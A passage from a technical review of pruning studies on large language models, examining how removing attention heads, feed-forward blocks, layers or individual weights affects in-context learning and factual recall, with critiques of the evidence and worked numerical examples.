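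Another result suggests that small differences between the curves may not mean much. On ReCoRD without examples, with 70% of the heads removed, the shared ranking gave better accuracy than ReCoRD's own. That would be unlikely if the importance scores were perfect. Averaging over 14 tasks perhaps removes some of the noise in each task's scores, and in this case the gain outweighed the loss of information specific to ReCoRD.

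### MathQA and LAMBADA

The shared ranking includes scores from all three of those tasks, so testing it on them is lenient. Bansal and colleagues also tested it on two tasks whose scores were not in the average, MathQA and LAMBADA. MathQA is a set of multiple-choice mathematical word problems. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a story passage, chosen so that people can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone.

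On MathQA, accuracy under the shared ranking stayed within one or two points of accuracy under MathQA's own ranking, and Bansal's group concluded that the shared ranking generalises well to this task. But the questions have five options, as Amazon's code shows, so guessing would score about 20%. The plotted accuracies lie roughly between 20% and 26%, whatever the number of examples, so OPT-66B was at best a few points above chance. In that narrow range, the two curves can't differ by much even if only one ranking keeps the right heads, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the shared ranking transfers.

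LAMBADA is a much better test because the model succeeds only if its most probable continuation is exactly the right word. Guessing therefore scores close to zero, while the plotted accuracies reach about 70%. The shared ranking did clearly worse on LAMBADA than the task's own ranking, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that it does not generalise as well to this task.

LAMBADA's own ranking had an unfair advantage, because Amazon's code provides only one set of LAMBADA passages and uses it both to score the heads and to measure accuracy. The benefit is probably small, since the procedure computes a single average per head and cannot adapt to individual passages. More likely, predicting an exact word in a story draws on heads that matter less for choosing between a few given answers, as most of the 14 tasks require. So there was a difference between rankings on the only unseen task that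 could reveal one.

### Overlap with induction heads

Bansal and colleagues also looked for induction heads among the important heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In the sequence A B C D A, an induction head at the second A attends to B, which helps the model predict that B comes next.

To measure prefix matching, Bansal and colleagues generated 100 random sequences of 25 to 223 different tokens and repeated each sequence four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The model cannot predict random text from memory, so the score isolates the use of earlier repetitions.

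A second score measures copying. Bansal's group fed random tokens directly into each head and calculated how its output would change the probability of each token in the sequence. The score is high if most of the increase goes to the token the head attends to most. An induction head needs to both attend to the right token and make it more probable.

Only a few heads in OPT-66B had high prefix-matching scores, all in layer 31 or above. Many more had high copying scores, mostly in layer 41 or above. Bansal and colleagues treated the few heads that scored high on both as plausible induction heads.

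They then added up each score over all 4,608 heads and calculated how much of the total was left as they removed heads from the shared ranking, starting with the least important. Removing heads at random would leave about 80% of the total after 20% of the heads were removed, and about 60% after 40%. Much of the prefix-matching total remained after the first 20%, and it began to fall steeply only after 40%, so unimportant heads tend to have low prefix-matching scores. The copying total fell quickly and steadily from the start, so copying is common among unimportant heads too.

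The heads that were important for prompts with examples generally had higher prefix-matching scores than those that were important for prompts without them. That fits the idea that a model relies on induction heads to use its examples, though the repeated layout of the prompts could produce the same effect. The total prefix-matching score fell less at first as heads were removed using the rankings for HellaSwag and ReCoRD than using the ranking for OpenBookQA. Bansal and colleagues infer that some tasks rely on induction heads more than others.

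"Rely" is too strong a word for this evidence. Amazon's code calculates the remaining total by adding up scores from the intact model, without running the pruned model on the repeated sequences. An induction head typically depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes on information about the preceding token. If pruning removes that earlier head, the induction head may stop working, but its score still counts in full towards the total.

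Depth could also explain part of the overlap. The first 30 layers have no prefix-matching heads. If many heads in those layers rank near the bottom for importance, removing them does not change the prefix-matching total, even if importance and prefix matching are unrelated among the later heads. Comparing heads within the same layer would rule this out.

Bansal and colleagues state in their limitations that they "do not claim a causal link". They compared two properties of the same heads, and a head could have both even if its prefix matching contributed nothing to the answers on these tasks. Testing the link requires removing the induction heads and comparing the damage with that from removing other heads, as Crosbie and Shutova later did in other models.

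### How common the shared heads are

High overlap between pairs of tasks does not guarantee that all 14 tasks have many heads in common. Suppose every pair shared 71% of their top heads, as ReCoRD and COPA do. This could happen if about 925 heads were in every task's top group and the rest of each group were chosen at random. It could also happen if each task drew its 1,382 top heads at random from a pool of about 1,950, but then only about 16 heads would be in the top group for all 14.

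The shared ranking is better evidence, since the model kept nearly all of its average accuracy across the 14 tasks with only the top 40% of heads in that ranking. In this sense a common set of heads exists, at least for English tasks that mostly ask the model to choose between a few answers. LAMBADA's results suggest that this set works less well for other kinds of tasks.

The claim that these heads are responsible for in-context learning is much harder to defend. The overlaps of 71% and 76% come from prompts with no examples, and the top 40% of the shared ranking was enough with or without examples. The tasks could share these heads simply because they all involve reading English, which would also fit Li and Subramani's results in other models.

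A direct test would rank the heads by how much removing each one reduces the ICL benefit, then compare the rankings between tasks where the examples help far more than they did here.

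## Removing feed-forward blocks

Bansal and colleagues removed feed-forward blocks as well as attention heads from OPT-66B and found that a much smaller share of the blocks could be removed without a large drop in accuracy. They concluded that the blocks play a critical role in in-context learning. This conclusion fits OPT-66B's few-shot accuracy, but the evidence that the blocks help the model use the examples in its prompt is weaker.

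### One block at a time

Bansal's group scored each of the 64 feed-forward blocks by removing it alone and measuring the drop in accuracy. With zero or one example in the prompt, removing any single block from the first 30 layers left accuracy about the same or improved it on the vast majority of tasks. With five examples, most tasks had important blocks in both the early and the later layers.

If the early blocks matter only when the prompt contains several examples, they may do something with the examples. Or the model may need them just to process the prompt, because a prompt with five examples is also longer and more repetitive.

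The scores varied widely among the later blocks. On WSC and MultiRC, removing one block could raise or lower accuracy by up to 20 points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a difficult task with long texts, such as MultiRC, may rely on particular blocks. Such reliance could explain why removing a block lowers accuracy, but not why it raises it.

Sampling error could account for some of the variation on WSC. If Bansal's group used the same 104 questions as Zhang and colleagues, a 20-point gap is 21 answers, and the difference between two models with unrelated answers has a standard error of 6.9 points. A 20-point gap would then be 2.9 standard errors, which would be rare for any one block. But 64 blocks and three prompt settings make 192 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 0.7 gaps that large. This is the worst case, because a model that has lost one of 64 blocks should still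 give many of the same answers, which makes the standard error smaller.

A more likely cause is a change in the model's preferred answer. Switching from always "yes" to always "no" would gain 20 points on a test where 60% of the correct answers are "no". The same cause could explain a result in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026). When they removed all the heads of one layer from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, its accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews rose from 62.3% to 78.0%, with no examples in the prompt. The test had 1,066 reviews, so chance can't explain the gain.

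### Removing several blocks together

Bansal and colleagues next removed the blocks cumulatively in steps of 10%, as they had done with the heads. Without examples, average accuracy held until about 20% of the blocks, or 13, were gone. With one or five examples, it began to fall sharply after 10%, or about six blocks, were gone.

The model still worked after any one of its first 30 feed-forward blocks was removed, but not after 30 were removed at once. This suggests that the blocks, like the attention heads, are partly redundant.

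On PIQA, Winogrande and RTE, accuracy without examples did not change even with 30% of the feed-forward blocks removed. RTE adds little to this evidence because it is small and is one of the tasks on which larger OPT models were not consistently better. Tropeano and colleagues list only 277 questions for it, which gives a standard error of about three points.

The ranking may have been poor, since it relied on the effects of single removals, which worked less well than the gradient score for Michel and colleagues. With a better ranking, or with new scores after each step, OPT-66B might have been able to lose more than 20% of its feed-forward blocks.

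Finally, Bansal's group removed heads and feed-forward blocks together, using one ranking of heads and one of blocks for all 14 tasks. The last column below gives the loss from removing the same share of heads alone, taken from the averages for the shared head ranking.

| Examples in the prompt | Heads removed | Blocks removed | Accuracy lost (points) | Lost with heads alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
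| 0 | 70% | 20% | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 4 | 2 |

Removing feed-forward blocks as well as attention heads changed the score by at most two points, and part of that could be rounding. In the test without examples, removing both took out about 24 billion of the model's 66 billion parameters. The five-point loss is still considerable, since the intact model scored only about 20 points above guessing.

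### One block is as large as 144 heads

Comparing 70% of the heads with 20% of the blocks overstates how much more important the blocks are, because a block is much larger than a head. One block has about 680 million parameters, as many as 144 heads, which is twice the number of heads in a layer. Removing 10% of the blocks takes out about six blocks with 4.3 billion parameters, while removing 10% of the heads takes out 461 heads with 2.2 billion.

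The gap between heads and feed-forward blocks is smaller when measured in parameters than in percentages. Under the shared ranking, the model could lose 60% of its heads, or 13 billion parameters, with a drop of one or two points. Without examples in the prompt, it could lose 20% of its blocks, or 8.7 billion parameters, so the ratio of removable heads to removable blocks is 3 to 1 by percentage but 1.5 to 1 by parameters. With examples, the limit for blocks was 10%, and the ratio is 6 to 1 by percentage and 3 to 1 by parameters.

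Smaller units also give the experimenter more choice about what to remove. After losing 60% of its heads, OPT-66B still had an average of 29 per layer, and these were the ones ranked most useful. Removing a feed-forward block takes away everything that half of the layer computes, useful or not. If Bansal's group had cut each block into 144 pieces and removed the least important ones across the model, it could probably have removed well over 20% of them.

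### How feed-forward blocks could help a model learn from examples

A feed-forward block cannot compare two examples, but it can change how the model represents them before the attention heads compare them. In *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) worked out what this change adds in a simplified transformer.

Each of their prompts contains $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i = f(x_i)$, followed by a new input $x_q$ whose label the model must predict. The function $f$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can learn it only from the examples. The attention is linear, which means that it leaves out the step (softmax) that normally turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1. When the functions are linear too, the best single attention layer predicts

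$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(x_q^{\top}\,\Gamma\, x_i\right) y_i,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a matrix fixed by training. Each label counts in proportion to how well its input matches the new one.

This formula fails on curves such as $f(x) = x^2$. If the example inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2, their labels are 4, 1, 1 and 4. With $\Gamma = 1$ and a new input of 2, the four terms in the sum are −16, −2, 2 and 16, which cancel, so the model predicts 0 instead of 4. More layers of the same kind do not help. Sun and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of any stack of linear attention layers is at least as large as that of the best linear function of the new input, which for $x^2$ is a flat line.

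A feed-forward block can solve the problem by computing $x^2$ from $x$ at every token. The labels are then a linear function of the new feature, the examples at −2 and 2 reinforce each other, and attention can fit the function. A quadratic function of four variables is linear in 15 features, counting the constant. If the block supplies all 15, one block and one attention layer can reach an expected squared error of $17/n$ with $n$ examples, or 0.085 with 200. If it supplies only 12, the error is at least 3, however many examples the prompt contains.

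Deeper models can divide the features among several blocks. Sun and colleagues trained such models with only 12 spare dimensions for the 15 features. The models still learned the quadratic functions from the examples, while a model with six attention layers and no feed-forward blocks did much worse. On cubic functions, a model did poorly if each block could use only the original inputs, not the features from earlier blocks. Removing an early block could therefore also impair later blocks that build on its output. That would fit the importance of early blocks for OPT-66B's five-example prompts, but the link is speculative because the theory concerns numerical functions and OPT-66B was answering questions in English.

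The proof also does not cover OPT-66B's attention, which is already nonlinear because it uses softmax. Feed-forward blocks are an efficient source of nonlinear features, but in principle a transformer does not need them. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that attention heads can do the same computation. Replacing GPT-3's feed-forward blocks this way would take 500 times as many heads as the model has, although those blocks have only twice as many parameters as its attention layers.

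### Attention layers against feed-forward blocks in newer models

Removing a whole attention layer, with all of its heads at once, allows a fairer comparison with removing a feed-forward block. According to *GatePrune* (2025), an attention layer typically has half the parameters of the feed-forward block beside it. He, Sun and colleagues made this comparison in Llama and Mistral models in *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024). They scored each attention layer and each feed-forward block by how much it changed the residual stream, measured as one minus the cosine similarity between a token's vector before and after. They then removed the lowest-scoring parts in one step, without retraining.

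The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 40-layer Llama-2-13B. The average covers eight tasks, including BoolQ and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects).

| Removed | Average | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 80.7 | 55.1 |
| 4 feed-forward blocks | 66.9 | 76.1 | 54.8 |
| 8 attention layers | 68.1 | 80.5 | 54.5 |
| 8 feed-forward blocks | 61.9 | 63.4 | 54.5 |
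| 16 attention layers | 66.1 | 79.2 | 48.2 |

Sixteen attention layers have about as many parameters as eight feed-forward blocks, but removing them lowered performance by 2.1 points on average, compared with 6.3 for the blocks. Size therefore doesn't fully explain why feed-forward blocks matter more.

The effect depends on the task, however. On MMLU, removing eight blocks barely changed accuracy, while removing 16 attention layers lowered it by nearly seven points. The contrast is starker in Llama-2-70B. Removing 16 of its 80 blocks lowered its accuracy on BoolQ from 83.8% to 53.6% but slightly raised its accuracy on MMLU, from 68.5% to 69.1%. A model that had lost a fifth of some general capacity would be unlikely to do so badly on one test and so well on the other. BoolQ has only two possible answers, so here too a shift in the model's preferred answer may be exaggerating the damage.

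The choice of blocks matters at least as much as their number. Mistral-7B scored 61.7% on MMLU after He and colleagues removed four blocks, close to the intact model's 62.5%. In another experiment, by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) and cited by Tropeano and colleagues, removing four blocks cut Mistral's MMLU accuracy from over 60% to below 30%.

Other pruning methods also tend to spare feed-forward blocks. When *FinerCut* (2024) removed 25% of the layers, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately, it removed mainly attention layers. The pruned Llama-3-70B had more than 20 consecutive feed-forward blocks after a single attention layer. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing half of Llama-3-70B's attention layers lowered performance by 1.8 points, while removing feed-forward blocks badly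 impaired the model's ability to tell tokens apart.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why attention layers are so dispensable. *GatePrune* proposes that deep attention layers learn during training to suppress their own output. But He and colleagues (2026) found the same redundancy in untrained models with random weights. If the redundancy exists before training, a low similarity-based score partly reflects the transformer's design and is a poor guide to what a trained layer does. Both effects could be present.

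These results don't show which parts of the model are needed to use the examples in a prompt, because He and colleagues (2024) report a single accuracy for each task and don't compare prompts with and without examples. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), which deleted individual weights, found attention and feed-forward layers about equally important for an in-context learning task.

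### When the model has to write out its answer

Nearly all of these tests ask the model to choose among given answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared such tests with tasks that require the model to write a solution. They removed about 25% of the layers, attention and feed-forward parts together, from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained the pruned models further on answers written by the intact ones.

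After this training, Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on writing tasks, which included programming, summaries and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Before any further training, the pruned model's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.9%, versus 79.3% for the intact model. Training the pruned model specifically on GSM8K problems raised its accuracy to 51.5% at best.

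A model can make a mistake at any step of a long solution, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested arithmetic with one-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Average accuracy across three models fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% with further training. Pruning had therefore removed some of the models' ability to calculate, apart from any trouble it caused with writing long answers.

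Shrestha and colleagues also had a language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen2.5-7B and 100 from its pruned and retrained version. Reasoning errors made up 67 of the intact model's wrong answers and 66 of the pruned model's, while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. They infer that calculation accounts for a larger share of the failures after pruning. But the pruned model failed on about 71% of the problems, compared with 11% for the intact model. Reasoning errors therefore rose from roughly 7% of all problems to 47% and made up most of the new failures.

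These results make the flat curves for OPT-66B less reassuring. Bansal's group measured accuracy mostly on multiple-choice questions, which can miss the loss of abilities needed for a written answer. But Shrestha and colleagues removed whole layers, so their results don't show whether removing the attention or the feed-forward half was responsible for the lost abilities.

### Removing layers to raise accuracy

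Removing the right layer can also make a model better at a task. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried removing each layer in turn, kept the removal that gave the highest accuracy on a validation set, and repeated the search on the smaller model. Unlike Bansal's procedure, this one remeasures every remaining layer after each step. It also removes whole layers and chooses them separately for each task and prompt setting.

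Naim and colleagues report Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with and without examples. They use eight examples for the two mathematical tasks, GSM8K-Hard and MATH500, and five for the others. The BIG-Bench task asks whether a logical expression is true or false. The numbers in brackets are the layers removed, out of 32.

| Task | No examples, intact | No examples, best pruned | With examples, intact | With examples, best pruned |
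|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Hard | 39.0 | 59.0 (1) | 60.7 | 60.7 (0) |
| MATH500 | 25.4 | 28.2 (2) | 44.0 | 49.0 (1) |
| MMLU | 48.8 | 53.8 (1) | 59.2 | 62.4 (4) |
| BIG-Bench | 77.2 | 85.6 (5) | 70.0 | 83.6 (5) |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.4 | 80.6 (4) | 78.2 | 83.1 (3) |

In the first row, removing layer 3 raised accuracy on GSM8K-Hard by 20 points when the prompt had no examples. Eight examples raised the intact model's accuracy by nearly 22 points, and no removal improved on that. Removing the layer and adding the examples seem to fix much the same problem, which may be the format of the answer. The prompt asks for the final number after a special marker, and the scoring extracts the answer from the model's text, so a correct solution in the wrong format could be marked wrong.

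Results for Lucie-7B, a model trained largely for French, support the same conclusion. Without examples, it scored 13% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer. Removing eight layers raised its accuracy to 54%.

The GSM8K-Hard result also shows that the ICL benefit can mislead as a measure. The benefit is 21.7 points in the intact Llama model but at most about 1.7 points without layer 3, because accuracy without examples is then 59.0% and no pruned model exceeded 60.7% with them. Removing layer 3 made the model much better without examples, which left less room for a benefit. The smaller benefit would therefore make layer 3 look essential to in-context learning even if removing it did not harm the model's use of examples.

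Naim and colleagues also searched for the smallest model that roughly matched the intact one on each task. Across the nine tasks, Llama could lose an average of 7.4 layers without examples and 6.9 with them. Examples only slightly reduced the number of layers Llama could lose, whereas they halved the share of feed-forward blocks that OPT-66B could lose. The main exception was GSM8K-Hard, where Llama could lose four layers in one setting and none in the other.

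All these models learned many tasks in training, which might explain why some layers are unnecessary for any one task. To test this, Naim and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch only to predict the values of linear functions from examples in the prompt. Several of its layers were still redundant, and some made the predictions worse. Since only the examples in the prompt identify the function, the redundant layers were unnecessary for in-context learning itself.

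## Deleting individual weights instead of whole parts

Removing one feed-forward block from OPT-66B deletes about 680 million weights. A finer method is to delete single weights throughout the model, so that every head and block stays in place but has fewer weights. In October 2023, Jin, Clement and colleagues used this method in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* to compare how well models recall facts from training with how well they use information in the prompt. Accuracy on factual questions fell once more than 30% to 40% of the weights had been deleted, whereas accuracy at learning a rule from examples held up until 60% or 70% had been.

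### Keeping each layer's output the same

Jin and colleagues mainly used a method from Frantar and Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023). They repeated some tests with Wanda, a simpler method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Both methods prune one weight matrix at a time, without retraining the model. If $X$ holds the inputs that a matrix $W$ receives on some sample text, the matrix's output is $WX$. SparseGPT looks for a matrix $\widehat{W}$ with a given share of zeros that keeps the squared error

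$$\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The sample text is 128 passages from ordinary web pages, with no data from the tasks.

Finding the best $\widehat{W}$ exactly would take far too long, so SparseGPT scores the weights and deletes those with the lowest scores. The score of weight $w_j$ is

$$\varepsilon_j = \frac{w_j^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}, \qquad H = XX^{\top},$$

which is the squared error that remains after deleting $w_j$ and adjusting the other weights to make up for it. Wanda uses the score $|w_j| \cdot \lVert x_j \rVert$, the size of the weight times the overall size of its input, and leaves the other weights alone.

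Suppose an output is $0.5x_1 + 2x_2$ and we must delete one of its two weights. The sample text has two tokens, with inputs (10, 1) and (20, 1).

| Method | Weights afterwards | Output on token 1 | Output on token 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0.5 and 2 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Delete the smallest weight | 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 125 |
| Wanda | 0.5 and 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| SparseGPT | 0.62 and 0 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 0.8 |

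Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weight, which is a bad choice here because that weight has a large input. Wanda scores the first weight 11.2 and the second 2.8, so it deletes the second. SparseGPT also deletes the second, then raises the first to 0.62 to restore part of the lost output.

In large models, a few input features are about 100 times larger than the rest, which may be why magnitude pruning fails so badly on these models. Frantar and Alistarh deleted half of OPT-66B's weights and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. It rose from 9.34 to about 4,200 with magnitude pruning, but was 9.32 with SparseGPT.

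A zeroed head adds nothing to the residual stream, while a head pruned with SparseGPT still adds a vector close to the original one. SparseGPT also selects the weights to delete without regard to the task, whereas Bansal's group ranked the heads by their effect on each task's answers.

### Questions with and without a passage

Jin's group tested OPT-13B, OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B on tasks that depend to different degrees on the prompt.

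In the closed-book tasks, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, the model has to recall the answer without any supporting text. The open-book tasks add a passage that contains the answer. They use NaturalQuestions and the 881 TriviaQA questions whose passages were short enough for the models. A model could still answer some open-book questions from memory, so DisentQA supplies passages with made-up answers that contradict the facts, and the model is right only if it gives the passage's answer. All question prompts include one solved example to show the format.

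Open-book questions test reading more than learning from examples. The classifier tasks are much closer to in-context learning. For each prompt, Jin's group drew a new random rule that assigns a label to any list of four whole numbers between −10 and 10. The prompt contains 32 labelled lists, split equally between the labels, and one list without a label. These are four of the examples in one such prompt, followed by the list to be labelled:

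```
[5, -5, -1, 6] = -1
[-10, 5, -9, -10] = 1
[-2, -2, 9, -3] = -1
[3, 6, -5, -8] = 1
...
[-3, 9, 0, -5] =
```

The rule here is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of the four numbers with a threshold. Other prompts used a small two-layer neural network or a decision tree with four labels. Each kind of rule had 2,048 prompts.

Since the rule is new each time, a model can only guess without examples, so any accuracy above chance comes from ICL. This makes these tasks far better suited to locating ICL than the ones used for OPT-66B, where five examples added about two points.

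However, a model could score well on these tasks without working out the full rule. In the prompt above, a simpler rule gives the right label for 31 of the 32 examples: add the last two numbers and answer 1 if the sum is below −6.

### How many weights each task could spare

The table gives the largest percentage of weights that Jin's group could delete while keeping average accuracy within 5% of the intact models' accuracy. The 5% is relative, so a score of 60% could fall to 57%. The last column covers two versions of Pythia-12B, an open model of about the same size as OPT-13B.

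| Task | SparseGPT, four models | Wanda | SparseGPT, Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | 40 | | |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| NaturalQuestions, open-book | 60 | | |
| DisentQA, made-up answers | 70 | | |
| Linear rule | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 60 | | |
| Decision tree | 70 | | |

Both methods impaired factual recall first, in every family of models. The linear rule withstood 20 points more pruning than closed-book TriviaQA with Wanda and 30 points more with SparseGPT. Some of the apparent robustness of in-context learning therefore comes from SparseGPT's adjustment of the remaining weights.

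The 5% threshold is also more lenient for the classifiers, because guessing between two labels scores 50%, while guessing on closed-book questions scores close to zero. A model that scores 80% on a two-label task when intact can fall to 76% and still pass, although it has lost 4 of its 30 points above chance, or 13%.

To rule out that the linear task was too easy, Jin's group repeated it with lists of eight numbers and found that the models could now lose 80% of their weights instead of 60%. A harder task is unlikely to need fewer weights. The intact models were probably closer to chance on the longer lists, so their performance had less room to fall. At 80%, perplexity on web text had risen from 11.5 to 45.3 for OPT-13B and from 6.6 to 59.9 for LLaMA-13B, which means these models predicted ordinary text very poorly.

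The question-answering results do not have this problem, and they show a gap in the same direction. The best evidence is DisentQA, where a model cannot answer from memory and average accuracy across models still held steady at up to 70% pruning. But OPT-30B's accuracy on DisentQA rose by 9.7% with pruning, which could hide a loss in another model when the scores are averaged.

### Attention weights and feed-forward weights

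Earlier research suggested that feed-forward blocks store facts while attention performs in-context learning. To test this, Jin's group pruned only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights of LLaMA-13B, then measured its accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA and the linear rule.

On TriviaQA, deleting 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy 14% more than deleting 60% of the attention weights. On the linear rule, the two kinds of weights appeared equally important. However, the feed-forward layers have about twice as many weights as the attention layers, so deleting 60% of them removes many more weights. This could explain part of the difference on TriviaQA. It also means that the average attention weight mattered more for in-context learning than the average feed-forward weight.

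This seems to conflict with the results for OPT-66B, which could lose 60% of its heads but only 10% to 20% of its feed-forward blocks. Both results can be right because the experiments differ. Deleting 60% of a block's weights leaves a working block, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to keep the block's output close to the original. Bansal's group removed everything the block computed. The tasks also differed, since many of those for OPT-66B required knowledge from training. If feed-forward weights matter most for facts, removing blocks would hurt performance on those tasks more than on the linear rule.

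Nobody has tried both procedures on the same model and tasks, so how much each difference contributes is a matter of inference. There is some evidence on the size of the units. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters in three ways. They fitted the formula

$$\frac{\text{score after pruning}}{\text{score before pruning}} = P_0\,(1-r)^{\alpha},$$

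where $r$ is the share removed and $P_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants estimated from the results. With half of the model removed, the fitted curves give 88% of the original score for SparseGPT, 63% for a method that makes the layers narrower and 49% for one that merges whole layers. The curve for merged layers fits the data poorly, but the order is what one would expect if larger units do more damage.

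### Deletion spread over the whole model

Jin's group conclude that a "relatively small fraction of weights" is responsible for in-context learning, and suggest that pruning could help find them. Their results support a weaker claim, that 30% to 40% of the weights can be enough for these tasks once SparseGPT has adjusted them.

SparseGPT kept those weights because they best reproduce each matrix's output on web text, not because of their role in in-context learning. It pruned every matrix by the same percentage, so the remaining weights are necessarily spread over the whole model. It also adjusted them to partly compensate for the deleted weights, like the weight of 0.62 in the example, so they are not simply a subset of the original model. Wanda does leave a true subset, but a different subset of the same size might do equally well.

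Finding the weights that in-context learning depends on would take a different experiment. One could delete weights chosen by their effect on the classifier tasks, then compare the result with deleting an equal number of other weights from the same matrices. Measuring accuracy on closed-book questions would show whether the damage was specific to in-context learning.

Jin's group also compared OPT models of different sizes that Meta had trained separately on the same amount of text. Going from 30 to 13 billion parameters lowered accuracy on closed-book questions by more than 5%, but on open-book questions even a 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the largest one. Learning rules from examples in the prompt was similarly insensitive to size. So the contrast between fact recall and in-context learning does not depend on which weights survive pruning. The group conjectures that this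 contrast arises because each new fact needs more storage, while one general learning procedure can serve many tasks.

### Few-shot tests of pruned models

A test with examples in the prompt does not necessarily measure in-context learning. Sun, Liu and colleagues gave models five examples of MMLU questions. After they deleted half of the weights with Wanda, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 39.3%, a loss of almost half its lead over guessing. In Jin's tests of larger models, deleting half of the weights left accuracy on the linear rule within 5% of its original level. The large drop on MMLU is probably another case of lost facts, because MMLU requires a great deal of knowledge and the examples mostly show how to answer.

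*D²Prune* (2026) describes a similar test as an evaluation of in-context learning. Llama-2 models are given five example GSM8K problems after 60% or 70% of their weights are deleted, and models pruned with the paper's own method score higher than those pruned with SparseGPT or Wanda. Without scores for the same models on prompts with no examples, it is unclear whether the paper's method better preserves arithmetic or the ability to learn from examples.

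In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of prompt. They deleted half of Qwen3-8B's weights with Wanda and asked it questions about passages in several languages, 200 per language. The first two columns show how many points lower the pruned model scored than the intact one.

| Language | Gap with no examples | Gap with one example | Increase in ICL benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
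| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The last column follows from the other two, because an example that narrows the gap by 18 points must have raised the pruned model's accuracy by 18 points more than the intact model's. The increases for Bengali and Telugu could be due to chance, since the standard error of a single accuracy is about 3.5 points with 200 questions.

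The model could still use an example after pruning, and in three languages the example helped far more than before. This doesn't show that pruning improved in-context learning, because the pruned model had more lost performance to regain. Wen and colleagues suggest that after pruning, the right answer often remains among the model's most probable continuations but no longer ranks first. When the pruned model failed to write the answer but could still pick it from a list, the answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth. An example could then move the answer back to first place, or it could just clarify what kind of answer the question calls for.

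These results also qualify the claim that models can still use context after pruning. When the prompt contained the passage but no example, accuracy in Swahili fell by 23.5 points. Jin's prompts always included an example, which may have hidden this kind of damage.

Models seem more fragile in tests that remove larger units. Sengupta and colleagues found that question answering collapsed early. With half of the model removed, their fitted curve fell to 27% of the original score for question answering, compared with 82% for reasoning tasks. They attribute this to the loss of stored knowledge. But their main question-answering test was CoQA, which supplies a passage, so it is closer to Jin's open-book tasks than to the closed-book ones. The difference may have more to do with the format, because CoQA requires a written answer while the reasoning tests are multiple-choice. The curve was also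 fitted to results from merging and narrowing layers.

Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, tested whether pruned models could turn requests into commands for household devices listed in the prompt. They removed layers and other large units from four models, then trained the models further. Models that use all their weights on every token could lose only a small share of them before accuracy fell sharply. The pruned models started getting details specific to the home wrong before they got the general type of command wrong.

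### Whether removable weights mean too little training

Bansal and colleagues suggested that large models may be undertrained for in-context learning, since many heads and blocks in OPT-66B contributed little to it. If so, models trained on more text per parameter should have fewer parts that can be removed with little effect.

The table compares OPT and LLaMA. Jin's group give OPT's training text as 180 billion tokens in one place and 300 billion in another, probably because the first figure is the size of the collection and the second counts repeated passages. The table includes both figures. Its last column shows the increase in loss on web text after SparseGPT deleted half of the weights, calculated from the perplexities that Jin's group report.

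| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, half deleted | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 6–10 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 0.04 |
| OPT-13B | 14–23 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-33B | 42 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 0.17 |

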